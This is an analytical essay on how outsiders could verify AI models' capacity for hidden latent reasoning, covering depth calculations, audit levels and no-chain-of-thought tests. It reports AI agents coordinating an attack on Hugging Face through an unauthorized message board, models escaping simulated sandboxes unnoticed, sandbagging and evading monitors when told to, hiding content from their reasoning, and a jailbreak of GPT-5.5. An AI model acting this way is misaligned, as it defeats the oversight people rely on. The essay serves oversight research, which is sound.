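Suppose a company has a model with 100 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 and a context length of 1,048,576 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and context length are 14 and 20. Each layer therefore contributes 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps, and the NLS depth is 9,300. If the company runs all the layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 18,600. If it instead lets the model take 1,000 Coconut-style latent steps in a row, the depth is 9.3 million. A full-bandwidth version would reach the same depth after writing 1,000 tokens.

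Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-weight model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 does not contradict this, since it comes from the other counting method and includes the sorting. The invented model with latent steps is more than 500 times deeper than any of these open models, a gap too large for any plausible disagreement about counting to explain.

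Looping is harder to spot. The looped model's depth of 18,600 is only slightly above that of the deepest open model and well within what the researchers would expect of a closed one. Still, running the layers twice doubles depth in one step, which is a large jump compared with ordinary progress. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If companies keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and put it into larger models in the usual proportions, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

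### What a company would have to reveal

For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed about a dozen settings, all of which they took from public code. A secret model may have features that Gemma lacks, and Redwood's rules add questions about training. Altogether, the calculation needs:

- the number of layers, which of them repeat, and the highest number of loops in use
- the hidden size, the width of the inner network, and the number and size of the attention heads
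- the type of attention in each layer, including how far back it looks, and any recurrent components
- the maximum context length and the size of the vocabulary
- the numerical precision, the rescaling steps, and any other operation that runs many small steps in sequence
- everything besides text that passes from one token to later ones, including which layers or loops share a cache
- any limit on the number of latent steps or, in a diffusion model, revision steps
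- whether the model stores memories in numerical form or changes its own weights during use
- whether agents exchange anything other than readable messages
- whether the outputs go back to pre-training on human material, whether the developer added tokens without human meaning, and whether gradients passed through any output

The list does not include the trained weights or the training data, and many of the items on it barely affect the result. Capacity depends mostly on layers, loops and channels that bypass text. Suppose an evaluator knew only that the invented model was a standard transformer with 100 layers, that none of them repeated, and that only text returned to the first layer. If the hidden size was between 8,192 and 32,768 and the context length between 131,072 and 1,048,576, the depth would still be between 8,600 and 9,700.

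The item about caches matters because the number of loops alone does not determine a looped model's depth, as Baert (2026) shows in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*. Geiping and colleagues described a way to save memory by letting different loops share space in the cache. Baert imagines a model with ten loops per token and cache space for only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first loop can read a result that the sixth loop produced for the previous token. Each token then extends the hidden chain by about five loops. After 1,000 tokens the chain could be 5,000 loops long, although the company could truthfully say that no token gets more than ten.

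Sheffield and colleagues agree that in this design, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. An evaluator therefore has to ask how the cache works and whether a company's figure covers one token or a whole output. Pachocki did not specify which in his statement about Astra.

A looped model has no single depth, because it can use more loops on one request than on another. Redwood Research suggests publishing the largest depth among near-frontier models that have non-trivial use, along with the depths of those that are widely used inside the company. Sheffield and colleagues add that it would be informative to know the greatest depth at which a model could readily run and still perform well. This last figure would be relevant to Greenblatt's worry about a dial, but nobody can calculate it from the architecture alone, because it depends on how well the trained model performs with extra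 loops.

### Where the measure strains

NLS depth overstates how much hidden reasoning DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, can do. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200, which is most of the model's depth. But the procedure takes in only sixteen numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. If they ignore the procedure, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

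They suggest that a company could justify an exception by revealing only how much computation the procedure uses and how many learned parameters it has. That seems reasonable for a table of sixteen numbers. They also considered larger gates that could cover the whole procedure in one step, but a bigger table would bring the problem back, and the definition would need further changes to keep the gates from covering parts of the network that perform actual reasoning.

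Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is less clear-cut. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary that the model updates at every token. This can make depth grow with the length of the text, since each update may depend on the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived this result for recurrent networks in general. But Kimi-K3's updates have a special mathematical form that lets a different circuit compute many of them in parallel, with only a moderate increase in depth. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so the parallel version counts even if the company runs the updates one at a time. Sheffield and colleagues find the extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacking ordinary layers.

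Estimates differ most for **text diffusion**. A diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles. Google's DiffusionGemma passes the current tokens from one revision to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the candidate tokens there. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 if those lists count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the lists count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, and the model typically stops after 12 to 16, but even a third of that figure would be far above 23,571.

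They then tested which assumption was better. They cut each list down to the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3%, and its scores on maths, coding and science questions held up. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. This is decent evidence that the lists are mostly guesses at the final text, though the researchers acknowledge that it is not conclusive. In one experiment, they asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text was missing a step that the answer depended on.

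Redwood's rules still give the high figure because the lists are a new kind of output. Sheffield and colleagues welcome the attempt to interpret the lists but expect such methods to work less well on larger models. The rules do treat a diffusion model that passes on only tokens as shallow, although the researchers suspect that its reasoning would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

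Some experimental models **learn during use**, updating their own weights while working on a task. A weight update can carry information from the last layer back to the first without any text, so Sheffield and colleagues count each update towards the depth. They do not count training that a company does between tasks, even constantly, because they regard it as separate from the model's reasoning. They accept that others might define the system differently. They are more worried about models that developers have specifically trained to make useful updates, because that training rewards a model for storing unreadable thoughts in its weights.

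**Memories and groups of agents** also complicate the depth measure. If a model can read numerical memories, think further and write new ones, the length of the hidden chain is limited only by how many times the model is used, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call its depth unbounded. For agents that exchange hidden states, depth is determined by the longest chain through the whole group. Parallel work adds no depth, so the measure doesn't capture the danger of many agents working side by side. Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text in between. This total would be about a thousand times as large for a thousand agents that share hidden states as for one agent.

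### How other definitions would decide

Redwood's third rule leaves the most to human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a developer has changed what the tokens mean to the model or has only trained it heavily. People also have to decide where a system ends, when an operation that takes little compute deserves an exception, and whether a simplified circuit still behaves like the original. Experts already disagree about methods that feed back a blend of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blends as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed, but Redwood's rules classify them as unreadable. For the invented model, 1,000 such steps would mean a depth of 9,300 if the blends are readable and 9.3 million if they are not.

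Sheffield and colleagues discuss two simpler definitions that would leave less to argue about. One would treat any point as readable if only a few bits of information pass through it, whatever they mean. The other would treat any point as readable if no gradients passed through it in training. Applied to the disputed designs, the three definitions give these results:

| Design | Redwood's rules | Few bits only | No gradients only |
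|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning that has become garbled | Low | Low | Low |
| New tokens without human meaning | High | Low | Low, if the model samples them like ordinary tokens |
| Coconut's continuous thoughts | High | High | High |
| Blends of tokens, without new training | High | High | Low |
| Diffusion that passes on only tokens | Low | High | Low |
| Weight updates during use, without special training for them | High | High | Low |

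The limit on bits is the easiest to check from an architecture, but a model that reasons in a made-up language would pass. The limit also needs a safeguard against models that store thousands of bits in the cache in one forward pass and merely read them out over the next few thousand passes. The ban on gradients depends on a fact about training that a company can state in one sentence, but future training methods may not use gradients in the present sense.

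A stricter option is to require that the chain of thought stay legible, or that the model perform just as well after another model has paraphrased its reasoning. Either requirement would address garbled text, which all three definitions in the table allow. But nobody could apply these tests until the company had trained the model, and a legibility requirement would tempt companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A more lenient option would ignore hidden loops that repeat only, say, once a day or once a week, and so permit some numerical memories.

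The choice of definition matters less to an evaluator who knows the facts listed above, because those facts are enough to apply Redwood's rules and both simpler definitions. A reader who sees only a company's published figure has to accept the definition the company chose.

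## What evaluators would be shown and how they could check it

On September 10, 2026, Redwood Research asked AI companies for verified reports on their architectures, evidence about how easy their models are to monitor, and a published policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning.

### The proposal

The reports would give the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all of a company's near-frontier models. A model is near-frontier if it is general-purpose, which excludes specialized image generators, and at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Internal prototypes count even if the company never plans to release them, because Redwood wants outside scientists to keep up with research on new architectures. Companies should ideally also report whether their agents exchange hidden states, store shared memories as numbers or read parts of one another's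 KV caches, since depth captures these channels poorly. A company could provide the same transparency in another way.

The evidence about monitorability would require much more access. Companies would publish their views on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, and ideally support them with stress tests. In one such test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Testers might start by asking the model to avoid detection and later fine-tune it to do this better. They could also study real misbehaviour and look for large steps of reasoning that the model never wrote down. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, judge whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public, leaving out trade secrets. Redwood suggests a review about every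 six months, and possibly an extra one whenever a new design produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

In its policy, a company would explain which architectures it thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning and how it identifies them. It would also explain what test results would convince it that such a design can still be monitored, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would publish any changes to the policy. Outsiders could then compare the policy with the depth reports. If a company had promised to stress-test every model above a certain depth, and its next report included a model above that depth, outsiders would know to ask for the test results.

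For the depth reports, Redwood thinks interviews could replace access to the architecture if employees could also blow the whistle. Interviews would not work for the stress tests, because nobody can run one without the model. Whether Redwood is right about the depth reports depends on whether interviews and whistleblowing would catch a company that miscounts, leaves a model off its list, changes a setting after the review, or lies.

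### Assurance levels

Auditors in other industries say how much confidence they have in a conclusion, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a similar scale for AI. Dean Ball, who called for auditors during the dispute over Astra, is one of the paper's authors. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | What auditors get | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
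|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, written statements, a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, internal documents, computing records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
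| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their cost estimates are rough and cover audits of a company's overall safety and security. Checking depth alone should cost much less, but the blind spots in the last column would remain. At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to find fraud.

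### Signed statements and METR's questionnaires

The easiest form of verification is a statement signed by a senior employee. It could give the depth of every near-frontier model as a multiple of an open model's depth, the highest number of loops in use, and every channel other than text that carries results forward. Preparing it might take engineers a few days. The evaluator would then have the company's commitment to a specific account, which is more than Pachocki's post on X provided. The signatory would also have a reason to check with colleagues before signing, since a later leak could prove the statement false.

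But such statements belong at AAL-1, where auditors take them largely at face value. If the signatory forgot a prototype, or another team doubled the number of loops the following week, the evaluator would have no way of knowing.

METR already asks companies for written assurances. It introduced an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR went much further for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, when it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some non-public information about them.

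METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without using its chain of thought. METR lists "architecture information" as the evidence. So several months before the Astra dispute, an evaluator had learned enough about four rival companies' designs to publish a conclusion about all of them. This is the best evidence that disclosure to evaluators is practical.

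METR used other evidence to judge whether monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR measured how well the models did on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning, and experiments tested how misleading the reasoning could be.

Still, the finding was a yes-or-no answer about one model per company, as of February and March. Redwood wants figures for every near-frontier model at regular intervals. A yes-or-no answer would not have settled the argument about Astra, because a model with three or four loops might pass the same test as a model with none.

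The contract between a company and an evaluator can also limit what the public learns. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard nondisclosure agreement. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

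A finding about a secret architecture always depends on non-public information, so under the same terms a company could suppress an alarming depth figure and approve a reassuring one. Redwood's plan needs a contract that guarantees the evaluator's right to publish at least the figure and whether they could confirm it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Evaluators could separately interview the engineers who designed a model, the team that runs it for customers and the researchers who work on prototypes, then compare their accounts. This might take two evaluators a few days. Brundage and colleagues include a few interviews with key staff in AAL-1 and interviews across the company in AAL-2.

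It is unclear how much an interviewer could verify without learning the architecture. An interviewer who asks only whether staff followed the published counting method will learn very little, but answers about how many layers there are, which ones repeat and what passes between them would amount to a description of the architecture.

Redwood also wants companies to apply their counting method to open-weight models, which allows a sensible compromise. The evaluator can reproduce those calculations in full. The company's engineers could then show that they used the same program on their own model, and answer yes-or-no questions about loops and hidden channels. The evaluator would have checked the method and would be trusting the company only about the inputs.

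Interviews are probably enough to detect large differences, since engineers would almost certainly notice if they had built a model that takes 1,000 latent steps in a row. Interviews are much less reliable for distinguishing a model with 1.8 times GPT-4's depth from one with 2.5 times. Someone could misremember which layers repeat, and the others in the room might not know enough to correct them.

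The whistleblowing process is meant to deal with lies and omissions. Someone with inside knowledge of Astra had already talked to The Information. A confidential channel would let such a person go instead to an evaluator, who could ask follow-up questions.

However, employees can only correct a statement they know about. If a company gives METR a confidential list of its models, a researcher whose prototype is missing from the list won't know it was left out. The company would have to show its staff what it told the evaluator, or publish enough for them to notice a false claim. Redwood's plan to publish the greatest depth among near-frontier models with non-trivial use would help, since anyone working with a deeper model would know the figure was wrong. A prototype that only five people know about would still be easy to hide. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend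 detecting withheld information through protected channels and even bounties for whistleblowers.

### Design documents and code

An evaluator given a confidential design document with the settings that determine depth could do the calculation itself with a few hours' work. It could then catch arithmetic mistakes, disagree with the company about what counts as readable, and notice a hidden channel the company had overlooked. The main drawback is that more people would know the design.

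Documents can also be wrong. Engineers change a model after describing it, and a summary written for outsiders may leave out an awkward detail. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to understand how a company produces its documents and the writers' incentives. A memo engineers wrote for one another before training is better evidence than a summary the policy team prepared for METR. Reviewing internal documents is typical of AAL-2.

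An evaluator who reads the code and configuration files on the company's premises gets closer to what runs. The code shows whether layers repeat and what they pass on, and a configuration file may set the number of loops. The evaluator should see the files used to serve the model as well as those used to train it, because their settings may differ.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but currently unfeasible. Companies have since allowed it at least occasionally. METR reported in June 2026 that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks the monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's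 notes. An evaluator would be unlikely to find these weaknesses from a description of the monitoring system.

During a visit, the company may choose what to show. The code in a repository may not be the code in use, and a research group may keep its prototype somewhere else. Hiding things is harder if the evaluator can pick models and logs at random. A review in which the evaluator has the authority to open anything would come close to AAL-3, while one in which the company selects the files would be closer to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

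### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what an on-site visit can involve. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let the investigators see. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who had three questions about Astra a few days later.

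They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, talked to nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work with the raw chains of thought. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly because they needed AI models to analyse so much text. A depth check would need the visits and interviews but hardly any of the computing.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, none of which was about architecture. The questions covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, how they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark they were working on contributed to their behaviour.

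Yet the investigation relied on an assumption about architecture, because the evidence for the agents' motives came mainly from their written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the word "interpretability" does not appear in the 91-page report. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal states. If that model could reason at length without text, the transcripts might have left out some of the most important planning. METR's spring finding offers some reassurance, but it covered each company's most capable model in February and March, and this model may not have been among them.

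About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI also removed some details about the model's training and use from Wijk and colleagues' published report. A company could easily leave such a model off a list, since no launch would prompt a safety evaluation. Redwood's plan would cover this model if it was as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, which seems likely.

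The investigators could get data only by asking OpenAI, so they needed a way to tell whether they had seen everything. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. At that point they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI then gave them a broader set, which let them account for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

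The investigators could not have told from the original 285 transcripts alone how many others were missing. They found out by comparing those transcripts with a second record. Someone checking a company's list of models also needs a second record, and the most promising one is the company's log of how it used its computing power.

Wijk and colleagues also handled censorship reasonably. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could put a notice at the top stating whether they thought important information was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. An evaluator who is not allowed to publish a model's layer count could use a similar notice to tell readers whether the missing details would change their view of the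 depth figure.

### Running the calculation on the company's computers

An evaluator could also check depth with a program like the one from Google DeepMind. The company would run the program on each model while the evaluator watched, and would share only the results outside the company. Engineers would first have to adapt the program to the company's software. After that, the main work would be investigating strange results like the one for Gemma 4.

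This would work well for Redwood's reports, because covering thirty prototypes would take little more work than covering one. The evaluator would know that the company had counted every model the same way and made no arithmetic mistakes, and would learn less about the design than from a document. Brundage and colleagues mention a related technology, PySyft, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested for evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, though so far only on small, non-production systems.

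The result is only as reliable as the code the company supplies. The company might supply an old version by mistake or a misleading one on purpose. The code for a single forward pass may also leave out the software that stores memories or passes information between agents. An evaluator who runs the calculator on the company's files without reading them may get a more precise figure than a careful code reviewer would, but have less reason to believe it. The check would reach AAL-2 if the evaluator also interviewed staff about what the code leaves out. It would approach AAL-3 if the evaluator could choose any of the company's models to check.

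### Proving that the inspected model is the one in use

The model that an evaluator inspects may differ from the one that people use. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures that show whether the two match. An evaluator could, for example, send the same prompts to the inspected copy and the public service and compare patterns in the answers. This would probably reveal different weights, as well as extra loops if the service used them on those prompts. But if the company ran the model at greater depth only for its own research, the comparison would miss it because the public service would still match the inspected copy.

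Stronger proof is possible in principle. At AAL-3, cryptographic records would link each model to the training run that produced it. At AAL-4, auditors would also verify the hardware, use tamper-evident logs and make unannounced visits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

This would be excessive for a routine depth report, because most false figures would probably come from mistakes, and a lie would require everyone who knew the design to stay silent. It would be easier to justify if companies or governments agreed on a binding limit, because each party would then gain from secretly exceeding it. Brundage and colleagues have such cases in mind when they suggest that AAL-4 might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

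Computing records would help auditors detect undisclosed models, since even perfect proof about one model would not reveal that another exists. Building a near-frontier model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so heavy unexplained use would suggest that the company's list of models is incomplete. Auditors would receive such records at AAL-2, but at the lower levels they would probably have to trust them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect undisclosed major training runs only at AAL-3, and only if the accounting is good enough. Even then, auditors might miss an existing model that a company had fine-tuned to run more loops, since this could take little computing power.

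A prototype left off the list of models is therefore the biggest problem for Redwood's claim that interviews and whistleblowing could be enough. These methods should reveal whether a widely used model relies on long latent reasoning, because many employees know about such a model. They offer much weaker protection against a small team with an unlisted model. Adding computing records to the interviews would help more than showing the evaluator the full architecture of the listed models.

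### Changes after the check

Any inspection can go out of date when the model changes. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and within six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final version was secure, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. Similarly, a company could increase the number of loops a model runs after an evaluator had verified its depth.

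Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse if any of those conditions changes materially. For depth, the list could be short: the same layers, no more than a stated number of loops, no new channels between steps, and no new near-frontier models. The company would tell the evaluator before changing any of these.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new review. A threshold such as a 50% increase in depth would be arbitrary but easy to apply. A new hidden channel should probably trigger a review whatever its effect on depth.

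Six months between reviews is long enough for a company to release several models. METR has already used a less demanding check in the interval. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire for an earlier risk report. A company could do the same for architecture with every major release, confirming in writing that the verified conditions still held or explaining what had changed. The evaluator would again rely on the company's word, but only about changes since the last full check.

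## Testing for hidden reasoning without knowing the architecture

An evaluator who checks a model's design always depends somewhat on what the company chooses to show. Testing the finished model avoids much of this dependence. Anyone who can use the model can stop it from writing out its reasoning, give it increasingly hard problems, and see where it starts to fail. If such tests were good enough, a company could reasonably refuse to disclose any details of its architecture.

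### Making a model answer at once

In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer without writing any reasoning first. If the answer is a single token, such as a letter or a number, the model does all its reasoning in its hidden states. Testers estimate how long a capable person would need for each problem and find the duration at which the model succeeds half the time. This duration is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

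Gould and colleagues built a large set of these tests for *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026. The benchmarks cover maths, logic puzzles, science and code, as well as skills a model would need for sabotage or for hiding messages in text. Most ask for a single token, and a few ask for a longer answer, such as a piece of code. The method corrects each score for guessing, so that a raw score of 70% on questions with four options becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. It then fits a curve to the results:

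p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the spring, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes). The interval is probably so wide because a model's success depends at least as much on the kind of problem as on how long it would take a person.

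### Astra outgrows the tests

Researchers later ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of these benchmarks. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. Scores rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths and from 28% to 92% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks.

These near-perfect scores made the horizon hard to calculate, since a benchmark that a model always passes shows only that its limit lies somewhere higher. The fitted curve became almost flat. It put Astra's success rate at 80% for one-minute problems and 50% for problems of two and a half hours, and it implies that Astra would solve 37% of problems that take a person 16 hours. Nobody had tested that, and it seems unlikely. The researchers tried several repairs:

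| Treatment of the results | Astra's no-CoT horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 single-token benchmarks as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes |
| Without the benchmarks that Astra nearly always passes | 9 minutes |
| Median of the 16 benchmarks that give a usable horizon on their own | 2 to 3 minutes |

The last two figures are probably too low, because they leave out the tests on which Astra did best. The second depends on failures the researchers made up. The estimate is over an hour with one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, and 16 minutes with twenty. The researchers guessed 15 to 40 minutes. A critic replied that Astra might well pass some of the imaginary tests, and that one could say only that its horizon was probably above eight minutes. That reading of the data seems right to me, though even eight minutes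 would be well above GPT-5.5's central estimate.

The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many consecutive steps it requires. Astra scored only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, although its time horizon on some other tasks ran to hours. On a benchmark that makes the model follow a chain of references, Astra followed chains of ten without an error. This may have taken fewer than ten consecutive steps, because a model can join neighbouring links in pairs, then join the pairs, and cover ten links in four rounds. Even results from a chain-following test therefore can't be converted directly into a number of layers.

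### What AISI and OpenAI measured

AISI's tests of unreleased models found a similar jump. According to 凤凰网科技, the December report by Taylor and colleagues found that Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. This nearly sevenfold increase is close to the sixfold increase from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to the 19 minutes in the table. The agreement is partly luck, since the other rows would give anything from no increase to a fiftyfold one.

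The report also covers an ability that affects monitoring more directly. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

In the other test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for the model code-named DERWENT and under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes these runs, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated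 actions. Because the monitor never read the chain of thought, this test doesn't show how much a readable one would have helped.

OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was mostly following instructions when it produced these results, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published research on models' control over their reasoning and described that reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

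OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But this is less reassuring the more Astra can work out without text, and the no-CoT results suggest that it can now work out much more than before.

Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, and code for scoring them, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

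### Why a model may be able to do more than it shows

A test result is a lower bound on how much hidden reasoning a model can do, because several things can make the model score below its full ability.

The first is **effort by the testers**. Companies train reasoning models to think in writing, so the models have rarely practised answering immediately. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to fine-tune a model heavily on similar tasks before measuring its no-CoT ability. Even small changes can matter. Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points when testers appended the irrelevant numbers 1 to 500 to each question. Outsiders with ordinary access usually can't fine-tune a company's best model, so they will tend to underestimate its no-CoT ability.

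Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, and OpenAI found that Astra can do it undetected when told to. Fine-tuning helps here too, because if testers reward correct answers, a model that has been holding back must resist the training to keep its score down. Redwood thinks some training of this kind is necessary, but nobody can be sure how much is enough.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. In one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning they were being monitored. A model's layer count does not depend on whether the model suspects a test.

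**Contamination** inflates scores. If a model saw the questions in training, it can recall an answer that a person would need an hour to work out. This affects every benchmark, but it is worse for no-CoT tests, because recalling an answer takes very little reasoning and looks exactly like fast hidden reasoning. Releasing datasets, as Guan and colleagues did, lets more people check a company's results but also makes later models more likely to train on the questions. For this reason, one set of questions that researchers used to compare Astra with Sol appeared online without the correct answers in the text. Freshly written private questions are better, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

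The test may also cover the wrong **mode**. A company can run a looped model with more loops internally than it does for customers, and it may be able to add loops to a model built without them. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of middle layers in finished models without further training. Simply repeating the block usually made the models worse, so the researchers replaced one large update to the hidden state with several smaller ones. A test of the public version would reveal nothing about a version modified this way.

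Even with the public version, testers have to trust the company to some extent. They used a special instruction and a low reasoning setting to make Astra answer at once, then checked the token counts from OpenAI's interface, which showed no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 samples. Those counts are probably accurate, since OpenAI charges customers by the token, but they are still the company's own account of what happened inside its system.

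Finally, testers can miss an ability because nobody has written a test for it yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any model current in October. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring that control did not exist. Testers also have to wait until a model exists, whereas its depth can be calculated beforehand.

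### Comparing hidden and overall progress

A smarter model will usually do better with or without a chain of thought (CoT), so a higher no-CoT score doesn't show that the company changed its architecture. Redwood suggests comparing the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with its score on a similar index for tests without written reasoning. If a new architecture raises the no-CoT score much more than past progress would predict, it probably allows disproportionately more latent reasoning. Redwood would have third parties verify the comparison, and would ideally build the no-CoT index around dangerous abilities, such as subverting oversight.

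Suppose that, in past models, every 10-point gain overall came with an 8-point gain without a chain of thought (no-CoT). A new model that gains 10 points overall and 16 no-CoT would stand out because its no-CoT gain is twice what the trend predicts. A model that gains 30 points overall and 24 no-CoT would fit the trend, even though its monitors would have to deal with more hidden reasoning than the first model's would. The comparison can detect a change in the balance between hidden and written reasoning, but it can't show that the amount of hidden reasoning is safe.

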